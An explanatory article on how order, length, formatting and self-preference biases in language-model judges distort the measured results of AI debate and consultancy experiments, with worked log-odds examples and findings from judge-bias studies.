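# Position, verbosity and self-preference biases of model judges in debate experiments

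## What a debate experiment measures and where the judge's biases enter

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the arguments and picks a winner. In most recent experiments the judge is itself a language model, often one that is weaker than the debaters or cannot see a text they can see. Researchers measure how often the judge picks the correct answer.

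That count depends on the judge as well as the debaters. Language models that compare two texts respond to things unrelated to truth, such as which text comes first, how long it is and which model wrote it. Unless an experiment accounts for these biases, they can make debate appear to succeed or fail.

### Why researchers study debate, and why models do the judging

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a limit of human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks to a machine, and they can assess others that they cannot perform, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. For a third kind of task, they cannot tell whether a finished answer is right. Methods for this third kind are called scalable oversight, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes as empowering a less capable evaluator to oversee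 a more capable model.

A second AI system can help the judge by attacking the first one's answer. OpenAI's plain-language companion piece, *AI safety via debate* (2018), uses the example of choosing a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska, and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, not compare every possible destination. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

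"AI safety via debate" also offers an analogy from complexity theory. Let the judge be an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P. With a statement x from one adviser, it can answer questions of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) accepts?", which make up the class NP. An opponent's reply y changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). If the turns keep alternating for a polynomial number of steps, debate between perfect players reaches PSPACE, which covers every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof, however, lets the theorist choose an H to suit the problem. An experimenter has to use an existing judge, and if that judge favours the longer speech, the theorem does not guarantee that the winning strategy is honest.

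The 2018 proposal called for a human judge, but Irving and colleagues expected human time to be scarce and suggested training models to predict human verdicts. Their small experiment used a machine judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, each claimed a label, and they took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that saw nothing else. Hiding the image from the judge let the experimenters use a debater that "knows more" in place of one that "thinks better", and most later work has kept this substitution. OpenAI said that the judges should eventually be humans, or models trained on human judgements.

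Researchers still use model judges largely because human judges are expensive. For the human part of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 people, kept 21 after a test phase, paid them $35 an hour and used more than a thousand hours of their time. People also remember the stories they have read, so each person could judge only one debate per story. A model judge has no memory of earlier debates. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million model calls for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, more than any panel of paid readers could match. However, a model can stand in for a human judge only to the extent that it makes the same sorts of mistakes.

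### One debate from start to finish

Khan and colleagues printed a transcript that shows the procedure. The question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a science-fiction story, which the debaters can read and the judge cannot. Both candidate answers call her Eddie's friend and neighbour. According to answer A, she joins him on a prospecting hike, where they find no radioactivity but enjoy lunch together. According to answer B, he teaches her all about isotopes on a hike behind the college. The experimenters assign each debater one of the two answers to defend.

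In round one, Debater A quotes a line about the pair having hiked and searched for most of the morning. Debater B quotes a passage in which Eddie explains how atomic scientists make elements radioactive. Both quotations are real, so a judge who stopped here would have little to go on. In round two, Debater A points out that the explanation takes place at dinner, after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. Debater B insists that the hike was also a lesson and quotes more of Eddie's talk about uranium. By round three, Debater B has retreated to claiming that Teena's education runs through the whole story, whenever the lesson took place. The human judge reads the full transcript and correctly picks A with 85% confidence.

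The correct answer, A, was also listed first, and Debater A's text came first in every round. A judge that always picks A would have returned the same verdict without reading anything. We can therefore infer very little from one correct verdict about why the judge reached it.

The debaters in this example wrote simultaneously, so each saw the earlier rounds but not the other's argument for the current one. In a sequential debate, one side replies to the other within the same round, so the second speaker gets a final rebuttal that nobody answers. Irving and colleagues foresaw that this could favor one side. Their remedies included simultaneous turns, and two debates per question with the speakers trading places. Even with simultaneous turns, the judge still reads one argument before the other.

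### What researchers compare debate with

The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for one assigned answer while the judge asks it questions and then decides. Experimenters run each question twice, with the consultant arguing once for the correct answer and once for the wrong one, so that the judge cannot do well simply by trusting it. Khan and colleagues took this baseline, and the practice of hiding the story from the judge, from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study in which most debaters were human. In earlier human debates on the same kind of question, judges could read the story briefly, and debate brought them no significant gain.

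Kenton and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the human cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They concede that it is probably a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use because the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. The simplest baseline is direct answering, where the judge sees the question and the two options but gets no help from another AI. For hidden-text tasks, the ceiling is the same judge answering with access to the full text.

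### Judge accuracy, win rate and Elo rating

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer, so computing it requires an answer key. Khan and colleagues measure it in self-play, where two copies of one model debate each other, so that neither side is more skilled at debating.

A debater's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks that debater's answer, right or wrong, so calculating it doesn't require an answer key. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, experimenters have the debaters switch sides and average the two results. Win rates are informative in cross-play, where different models debate each other, but not in self-play, where the average is one half by construction.

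The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, condenses many win rates into one score of persuasive skill per debater. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Kenton and colleagues divide the rating difference by 500 instead of 400, so the same lead on their scale means winning about 61% of the time, and the two studies' ratings can't be compared without converting them. Both studies also rate each model separately for arguing the correct answer and for arguing the wrong one. The gap between these two ratings measures how much arguing for the correct answer helps a debater.

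High judge accuracy can mislead even when the judge is unbiased. Models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend a falsehood, and Khan and colleagues note that if the wrong side conceded every time, accuracy would reach 100% but the protocol would be useless. They therefore tuned their debaters for persuasiveness instead of judge accuracy. But persuasiveness here means winning the judge's vote, so a judge that prefers long speeches will rate the more verbose debater higher.

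### The two studies behind most of the evidence

Khan and colleagues, whose main result is that debate raised model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%, worked mainly with QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They kept science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (the word fragments models read). They used only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly and that fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds to skim got right. For the wrong option, they used the answer annotators had marked as the best distractor.

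The judge could not see the story, so the debaters needed a way to prove that their quotations were real. A simple program compared each quotation with the text and marked exact matches as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those. The team hid the text because in their earlier trials, where the judge and debaters had the same information, the judge could rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate.

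Kenton and colleagues tested whether results from one reading task carry over to other kinds of gap between judge and debater, and found more mixed results. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters see a text that the judge does not: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of the graduate-level science test GPQA with an expert's explanation. In five others, the judge and debaters see the same material, so any gap between them is in skill or knowledge. These five cover general academic knowledge, common misconceptions, formal logic, school mathematics and the ordinary version of GPQA. The ninth, MMMU, combines college-level questions with images.

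| | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges | GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B | Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Debaters in the main comparison | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | Gemini Pro 1.5, best-of-4 |
| Debaters in cross-play | 20 variants of four models, three rounds | 5 variants of four models, opening arguments only |
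| Main debate format | three simultaneous rounds | three simultaneous rounds |
| Length control | 70 to 150 words per argument, with rejection or cutting of the rest | a prompt asking for at most 150 words |
| Order control | each transcript judged in both orders | random answer order, with fresh debates for the reverse order where both were run |

Best-of-N in the table means that the debater model drafts N arguments and a scoring model keeps the most persuasive one. Order-swapped judging means that the judge evaluates the same transcript twice, with the two sides' places exchanged. The arguments stay the same, so any change of verdict must come from the order or from randomness in the judge. A fresh debate also changes the words, so a different verdict could come from those instead.

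Every judge and debater in both studies dates from 2024 or earlier and is far behind current systems, so the size of a bias in GPT-3.5 is weak evidence of the bias in a judge that someone would choose today. The studies' designs remain useful because later experiments face the same choices about order, length and which models judge which debaters.

### The three biases, and when they become confounds

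Position bias in a debate has two forms. Answer-order bias is a tendency to pick an answer because of its place in the list. For example, a judge asked whether a bridge opened in 1931 or 1934 might pick 1931 when it is listed first, and 1934 when the experimenter changes only the order. Speaking-order bias is a tendency to favor a debater because of when they speak. A judge might side with whoever speaks last, even when that debater's closing speech only repeats their opening one.

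Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer text even when it is no better. Suppose one debater quotes the single log entry that dates a shipwreck to March, the other paraphrases the weather that spring in four times as many words, and the judge picks the second debater. That preference would be sound if the extra words contained extra evidence.

A Gemini judge shows self-preference if it keeps choosing a Gemini model's argument about a contract clause over an equally good one by a GPT model. If the Gemini argument is better, the same choice is correct. Telling the two cases apart requires some measure of quality that does not come from the judge.

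These biases do not always invalidate an experiment. If a judge misreads one transcript in ten at random, its accuracy falls and the results become noisier, but with enough questions the better debater still comes out ahead. A bias becomes a confound when it correlates with the difference being tested. For example, if one model usually writes 140 words and its opponent writes 80, a judge that favors length will inflate the first model's win rate. Adding more questions will not correct this error and will make the misleading result look more certain.

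Whether a bias lines up in this way depends on the design. A judge's preference for one model family favours neither side in self-play, where both debaters come from the same family, but it can reorder the ratings in cross-play. Biases can also affect comparisons between protocols. Answer-order bias can affect debate, consultancy and direct answering, since the judge always chooses between two listed options. Verbosity bias and self-preference act only on arguments, which direct answering lacks, so when debate is compared with direct answering, these two biases can affect only the debate score.

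## How a judge's bias changes the measured result, and when it cancels

The simple model of a single verdict below shows how large these distortions can be. Its inputs are invented round numbers, so the results illustrate how a bias works and do not estimate any real judge's bias.

### The pull of the evidence and the pull of the place

The model uses log-odds. If a judge is right with probability p, the odds of a correct verdict are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, log-odds of 1 to 73%, and log-odds of 2 to 88%. Separate influences on a verdict can be added on this scale, whereas adding percentages could give a total above 100.

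Let d be the pull of the evidence towards the correct answer, and let b be the order bias, the judge's pull towards whichever answer is in its favoured place. The log-odds of a correct verdict are

- d + b when the correct answer is in the favoured place
- d − b when it is in the other place.

Sports statisticians call b the home advantage. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits the idea to Davidson and Beaver, who in 1977 multiplied the home team's strength by a constant whose logarithm is b.

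When d = 1, an unbiased judge is right 73.1% of the time. A judge with bias b = 1 is right 88.1% of the time when the correct answer is in the favoured place, and 50.0% of the time when it is not. An experimenter who makes the mistake of always putting the correct answer in the favoured place will therefore report 88%. According to Kenton and colleagues, the single-order runs by Khan and colleagues always listed the correct answer first, although the main results of Khan and colleagues used both orders.

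If the experimenter balances the orders, the judge's score is the average of 88.1% and 50.0%, or 69.0%. Balancing removes the inflation but leaves the score 4 points below the unbiased judge's. The bias adds 15 points in one order and subtracts 23 in the other, because a verdict that is already likely to be right has less room to improve. With a stronger bias, b = 2, the balanced score falls to 61.1%.

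An uneven split of correct answers between positions can hide a judge's bias. If the correct answer is in the favoured position on 60% of the questions, the judge with b = 1 scores 72.8%, almost the same as an unbiased judge. The bias raises its accuracy on those questions and lowers it on the rest, and the two effects nearly cancel in the total.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of the loss for judges that compare chatbot answers. D is the difference between how often the judge picks the first and the second of two equally good answers. When the two sides are nearly equal, averaging over both orders multiplies the apparent effect of the evidence by about 1 − D². In the example D is 0.46, so the factor is 0.79. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8, which leaves only 36% of the effect. For small biases, the loss grows roughly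 with the square of the bias b, so halving b cuts the loss to about a quarter.

Liu and colleagues checked the formula on real judges. They estimated each judge's order bias on one set of questions and its response to quality on another, with and without a term for order. Across the 15 judges with usable estimates, the observed and predicted losses correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Averaging over both orders left the median judge with 93% of its sensitivity to quality, but Llama-4-Scout with only 54%. Most of these judges therefore lose little sensitivity, but an experimenter can't assume the same of any particular judge.

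### Averaging accuracy and averaging log-odds

The experimenter can recover the lost points by averaging log-odds instead of accuracies. The judge's accuracies in the two orders, 88.1% and 50.0%, correspond to log-odds of 2 and 0. These average to 1, because the bias terms +b and −b cancel, and log-odds of 1 convert back to 73.1%. Averaging the accuracies before converting to log-odds gives only 0.80.

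*Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) describes two ways to correct for order bias. One averages the judge's probabilities over both orders, which makes its preferences consistent but does not remove the loss. The other estimates the order bias, b, by fitting a home-advantage term, and so can remove it.

This method recovers the unbiased accuracy exactly only if the evidence is equally strong on every question. Suppose d is 0 on half the questions and 2 on the other half, with b = 1 throughout. An unbiased judge would score 69.0%. Averaging the overall accuracies from the two orders gives 67.1%, while averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 69.8%, which is closer but slightly too high. The method also fails if the judge gets every question right in one order, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Liu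 and colleagues avoid infinite estimates of the order bias by adding a penalty to the fit.

The 69% is the figure to report to someone who plans to use this judge with randomly ordered answers. The 73% is better for comparing protocols, because it describes how well the debates separate right from wrong answers for a judge without the bias.

Expected accuracy is the same, 69.0%, whether one randomises the order for each question or judges every transcript in both orders. Kenton and colleagues compared these two designs, found no significant difference in mean accuracy, and concluded that randomising is enough. The model predicts no difference even for a badly biased judge, so their finding is a good reason to skip the second judgement but does not show that the bias is harmless.

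### How the loss distorts a comparison of protocols

Order bias can change how protocols rank, because the number of points a protocol loses depends on b, and b can differ between protocols. The ranking would stay the same if every protocol lost the same number of points. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often had a stronger order bias in debate than in the other protocols. As a hypothetical example, debate might have d = 1 and b = 1, while consultancy has slightly weaker evidence (d = 0.8) and a much smaller bias (b = 0.3).

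| Where the correct answer appears | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either place, unbiased judge | 73.1% | 69.0% | +4.1 points |
| Always the favoured place | 88.1% | 75.0% | +13.1 points |
| Always the other place | 50.0% | 62.2% | −12.2 points |
| Each place half the time | 69.0% | 68.6% | +0.4 points |

With a fixed order, the experimenter could report either success or failure for debate from the same arguments and the same judge. The balanced design avoids both errors but shrinks a real lead of 4 points to about 0.4 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point lead at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 1,900 independent verdicts per protocol. Detecting the smaller lead takes more than 200,000. A report of "no significant difference" from a balanced experiment could therefore mean that debate gave no benefit, or that the judge's bias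 cancelled most of it.

Comparisons with direct answering have the same problem. If the judge relies more on answer order when it has no arguments to read, the distortion is in the opposite direction and makes debate look better than it is.

### Adding skill, length and family

Order is only one of the biases. A fuller model predicts whether debater i beats debater j:

log-odds that i wins = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + aT + bP + cL + fF

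The letters stand for the following:

- sᵢ and sⱼ are the debaters' skills.
- T is +1 if i argues for the correct answer and −1 if j does, and a is the advantage of arguing for the correct answer.
- P is +1 if i is in the favoured place and −1 if j is, and b is the order bias.
- L is the logarithm of i's length divided by j's, and c is the verbosity bias.
- F is +1 if only i belongs to the judge's model family, −1 if only j does, and 0 otherwise, and f is the self-preference.

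Liu and colleagues use nearly the same equation, with separate biases for each judge. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) replaces the family term with a separate affinity for each pair of judge and model. Neither equation includes the term aT, which is needed in debate because experimenters assign one side the wrong answer. A debate judge can also have two order biases, one for the order in which the answers are listed and one for the order in which the debaters speak. If an experiment always changes an answer's listed position and its debater's speaking turn together, the regression can estimate only the sum of the two biases.

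In self-play the skill and family terms are zero in every debate, but the length term may not be. Two copies of one model may write equally long arguments on average, but the copy defending the wrong answer might need more words to explain away an awkward passage. If that extra length shifts the judge by 0.3 towards the wrong answer, accuracy in a debate with a = 1 and no order bias falls from 73.1% to 66.8%. If length differences favour each side equally often, they don't favour either side overall, but they still reduce accuracy somewhat, as a balanced order bias does.

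In cross-play, these differences directly affect the ratings. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 points on the Elo scale that Khan and colleagues use. Suppose c = 1 and two equally skilled debaters always write 140 and 80 words respectively. The one that writes more wins 64% of the time, which gives it a lead of about 97 points. Swapping the order or the assigned answers does not reduce this lead, because each debater still writes the same amount. Similarly, a family preference of f = 0.3 adds about 52 points against a debater from outside the family. Order bias favours neither debater when the orders are balanced, but with b = 1 it shrinks a true lead of 174 points to 139.

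Consultancy has only one speaker, so nothing offsets that speaker's influence. The judge's pull towards the consultant's answer, u, includes the effect of the consultant's skill and of any preference the judge has for long text or for models in its own family. The log-odds of a correct verdict are d + u when the consultant argues for the correct answer and d − u when it argues for the wrong one. This is the order-bias equation with u in place of b. Experimenters run both cases equally often, so with d = 0.8 and u = 1, average judge accuracy is 65.4%. If a preference for long arguments raises u to 1.5, accuracy drops to 62.0%.

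The model predicts that judge accuracy falls as consultants become more persuasive, and Khan and colleagues observed this. The model also implies that verbosity bias and self-preference can exaggerate debate's lead over consultancy, because they largely cancel in self-play debate but not in consultancy.

| Term | Judge accuracy in self-play debate | Cross-play ratings | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
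|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | cancels | remains, as intended | lowers accuracy |
| Order, when balanced | lowers accuracy | shrinks the gaps | lowers accuracy |
| Length | cancels unless one side tends to write more | favours the longer writer | lowers accuracy |
| Shared family | cancels | favours the judge's relatives | lowers accuracy |

### Fitting the terms to data

If an experimenter records the order, length and model family for every verdict, a logistic regression can estimate the biases and subtract them. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this for length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with the answers of a fixed baseline model. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with terms for the models, the length difference and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length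 term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the chatbot would win if both answers were equally long.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling the same model to be either concise or detailed. Its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. They suggest handling other biases the same way, by adding terms for them to the correction.

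Correcting for length can also introduce errors. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on the length term reduced the inflated figure to 12.2%. In debate, longer arguments can contain more evidence, so setting the length term to zero could also discard some of the evidence the judge was supposed to weigh.

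The regression can separate two influences only if they vary independently. The experimenter can easily vary order by showing the same pair both ways, but length is harder. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that if each competitor has a fixed length, comparisons reveal only the sum of its quality and its length advantage. If a debater always writes 140 words, more debates can't show whether it wins because it argues well or because the judge favours its length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises the same concern about AlpacaEval's length correction, which needs both short and long answers from every model, and proposes prompting models for both. A debate experimenter can do this by running each debater under several word limits.

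A judge's model family raises a similar problem. Liu and colleagues give the example of two models compared by two judges, one from each model's family, where every comparison comes out even. The models might be equally good and the judges unbiased. Or the first model might be better, but its own family's judge is biased against it and the other judge is biased towards the second model. The verdicts would be the same in both cases, but a judge from a third family can distinguish them if it favours neither model.

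Adding bias terms can also make results less accurate when the judge has no bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that, with a simulated unbiased judge, a model with bias terms found 79% of the truly best items, while simply counting wins found 86%. But leaving out the term for a large bias can be worse. When Liu and colleagues ranked six chatbots from model verdicts, a fit without a term for answer order put claude-v1 first. Adding the term put GPT-4 first and reproduced the ranking from human votes.

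### Telling random flips from bias

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same transcript because it samples its words at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges repeated 29 comparisons, and their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average. One judge's verdict on one reasoning question flipped 56% of the time. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes verdicts more consistent but not always identical. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o's self-consistency at temperature zero was about 97%.

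Random variation in a judge's verdicts raises the flip rate, the share of transcripts on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped. Suppose an unbiased judge has a settled opinion on every transcript but reports the opposite at random 10% of the time. Swapping the order will change its verdict on 18% of transcripts, because this happens whenever exactly one of the two reports contradicts its opinion. An experimenter who saw only the flip rate might mistake all of these changes for order bias.

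The same noise makes order bias look smaller when the experimenter measures it as a difference in accuracy. Suppose the judge's settled opinions are right 90% of the time in one order and 60% in the other. With 10% random flips, the observed figures are 82% and 58%, so a gap of 30 points appears as 24. Wei and colleagues undo this with the formula

settled accuracy = (observed accuracy − q) / (1 − 2q),

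where q is the probability of a random flip. They estimated q by asking for each verdict five times, separately for each order, because the judges were not equally consistent in both.

Repeated judging can also reveal order bias when the judge doesn't have settled opinions. For one transcript, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the judge picks a given debater in the two orders. The disagreement rate between verdicts from different orders exceeds the average rate within an order by exactly (p₁ − p₂)². This excess is zero if the judge is erratic but has no order bias. In the first example, where the probabilities were 88.1% and 50.0%, verdicts disagree 50% of the time across orders and an average of 35.5% of the time within an order, so order bias accounts for the difference of 14.5 percentage points.

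Repeating a comparison in the same order cannot reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a milder case in the small model Qwen 3 8B. The model's agreement with itself across repeated runs exceeded 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but it favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts when it judged every pair in both orders.

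## Tests of order, length and style bias in model judges outside debate

Most measurements of these biases come from a simpler task than debate, in which the judge reads a question and two independent answers and picks the better one. Experimenters can change the order, length or formatting of the answers while keeping their content the same, so they know what caused any systematic change in the verdicts.

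### The first tests of order and padding

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) popularised model judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and measured some of the judges' faults. Their MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. To test order bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

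Claude-v1's preference for the first answer was partly a response to the label attached to that answer. With the default labels, it chose the first answer in both orders on 75% of the pairs, but that figure fell to 11% after Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants. They concluded that it favoured the name "Assistant A". Debate transcripts also label their speakers, so swapping the debaters' places will not cancel this kind of bias if each debater keeps its label.

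The test for verbosity bias used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the rephrased items were placed before the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

They also tried to reduce order bias by adding three worked examples of good judgements to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% but quadrupled the cost per call. They warned that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

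### Order bias when the two answers are close

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran the swap test on a much larger scale, with 15 judges and more than 150,000 verdicts. They used three measures:

- *Repetition stability* is how often a judge repeats its most common verdict when it sees the same prompt several times.
- *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders. With two options, it equals one minus the flip rate.
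- *Preference fairness* shows which place the inconsistent verdicts favour. It runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to +1 for one that always picks the second.

Shi and colleagues calculate preference fairness from p, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first position both times, and r, the share on which it picks the second position both times. They weight each share by its fraction of the inconsistent pairs and subtract, which gives r·r/(r + p) − p·p/(r + p). This simplifies to r − p, which they then rescale.

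GPT-4's repetition stability on MT-Bench was 0.97 but its position consistency was only 0.82, so random variation does not explain most of its inconsistency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 0.82 for position consistency, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.57. The favoured position changed with the material. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost balanced on MT-Bench, with a fairness score of 0.01, but leaned towards the second answer on a set of software-development tasks, with a score of 0.22. Debate experimenters therefore can't infer which position a judge will favour from other people's results.

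A balanced average can also hide inconsistent verdicts. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini chose the first and second answers almost equally often across MT-Bench, yet it changed its verdict on 14% of pairs when the order changed. Some of those changes were probably random, but an experimenter who checked only the average would have missed all of them.

Shi and colleagues also found that judges become less consistent as the two answers get closer in quality. They measured the quality gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, counting each inconsistent verdict as half a win. This measure creates part of the relationship, because inconsistent verdicts pull the win rate towards 50%. If consistency is C, the gap cannot be larger than C/2, so a gap of 0.4 requires a consistency of at least 0.8.

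Other tests, which avoid this circularity, mostly give similar results. Norman and colleagues compared MT-Bench with JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. The average flip rate of 17 judges was 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026, flipped less often on JudgeBench (about 2%) than on MT-Bench (about 4%). They picked the right answer on about 96% of JudgeBench pairs, so the pairs that weaker judges found hard were easy for these two.

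The flip rate of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b varied with the material it judged. Norman and colleagues measured 5% on MT-Bench and 12% on JudgeBench. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found about 20% on pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found about 24% on pairs of equally long summaries of the same news article. The prompts and the rules on ties also differed, so closeness in quality may not explain the whole range.

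A constant order bias could produce this pattern. In the log-odds model of the previous section, changing the order reverses a settled verdict only when the effect of the evidence, d, is smaller than the order bias, b. As the answers get closer, d is smaller than b on more pairs, so the flip rate rises even though b stays the same.

Debate experimenters deliberately make both sides plausible, using strong distractors and arguments selected for persuasiveness. A judge that reverses its verdict on 4% of ordinary chatbot answers could therefore do so far more often on debate transcripts.

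The vulnerable pairs are hard to spot from their wording. Zarei and colleagues compared the summaries' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The average similarity was 0.876 for pairs on which a judge flipped and 0.868 for pairs on which it was consistent. But all the pairs were close paraphrases, so this test covered only a narrow range of similarity.

The layout of the prompt also affected which position the judge favoured. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs when the article came before the summaries, and on 7% when the article came after them. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The order of the question, answer options, instructions and transcript in a debate prompt might likewise affect which side the judge favours.

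### Separating a preference for length from a preference for completeness

A model judge may pick the longer of two answers because of its length or because it covers more. Soumik (2026) used two kinds of answer pairs to separate these explanations in *Judging the Judges*, which has the same main title as a different paper by Shi and colleagues.

In the padded pairs, a model expanded a short answer with elaboration but no new facts, from 64 words to 178 on average. In the truncated pairs, a program cut a thorough answer of about 485 words to 182, so the longer version was more complete. A judge biased toward length will pick the longer text in both kinds of pair, while a judge that rewards completeness will pick the full answer over the truncated one but call the padded pairs ties or prefer the shorter version.

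Soumik scored each bias as the share of verdicts that favored the feature being tested minus the share that went against it. For length, a score of +1 means the judge always picked the longer answer, and 0 means it had no overall preference. The style scores in the table come from answers with the same content in two formats, plain prose and markdown (a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text).

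| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter in padded pairs | The same, after step-by-step reasoning | Chose full answer over truncated one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |

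All five judges favoured complete answers, but Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini models also favoured padded ones. Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for shorter answers is less certain. Its score of −0.12 on 50 padded pairs is a net difference of six verdicts, and the score became slightly positive when the model reasoned step by step before judging.

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict across 21 judges on MT-Bench. Their judges included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two that favoured padding most in Soumik's test. Ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so a judge biased towards length could still show no correlation if the longer answers were slightly worse. Soumik's pairs are better evidence about length itself because they keep the content nearly constant, although they are few and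 one model wrote all the padding.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, measured how often an edit changes a judge's verdict. Their benchmark, CALM, covers 12 biases and six judges. Lengthening an answer without adding information changed from 2% of verdicts (GPT-4o) to 12% (Qwen2). Repeating the comparison without any edit changed at most 3%. These figures do not show the direction of the change, which varied, as some judges disfavoured very long answers while others favoured them.

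Small differences in length can accompany large differences in win rate. When Zarei and colleagues let four models write summaries without enforcing a length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were on average 13 or 14 words longer. They then made the models rewrite until each summary was close to 10% of its article's length, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Some of this drop may reflect content, because a few extra words can add a fact.

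Asking for a word count did not reliably control length. Only 60% of gpt-oss-120b's first drafts and 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's came within 10% of the requested count. The word limit in Kenton and colleagues' debates was also only a request, and because it was a maximum, one side could write much more than the other without exceeding it.

### Formatting, and why the order score was so low

Soumik's style scores were mostly larger than the length scores. To check whether markdown was easier to read, two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two readers are too few to be conclusive, but the gap is large. The preference also depended on the subject, as Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics but showed no overall preference in creative writing.

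As with length, this preference should largely cancel in self-play debate, but in cross-play a model that habitually uses headings and bullet points could gain rating points from them. Experimenters can prevent this by removing the formatting before the judge reads the transcript.

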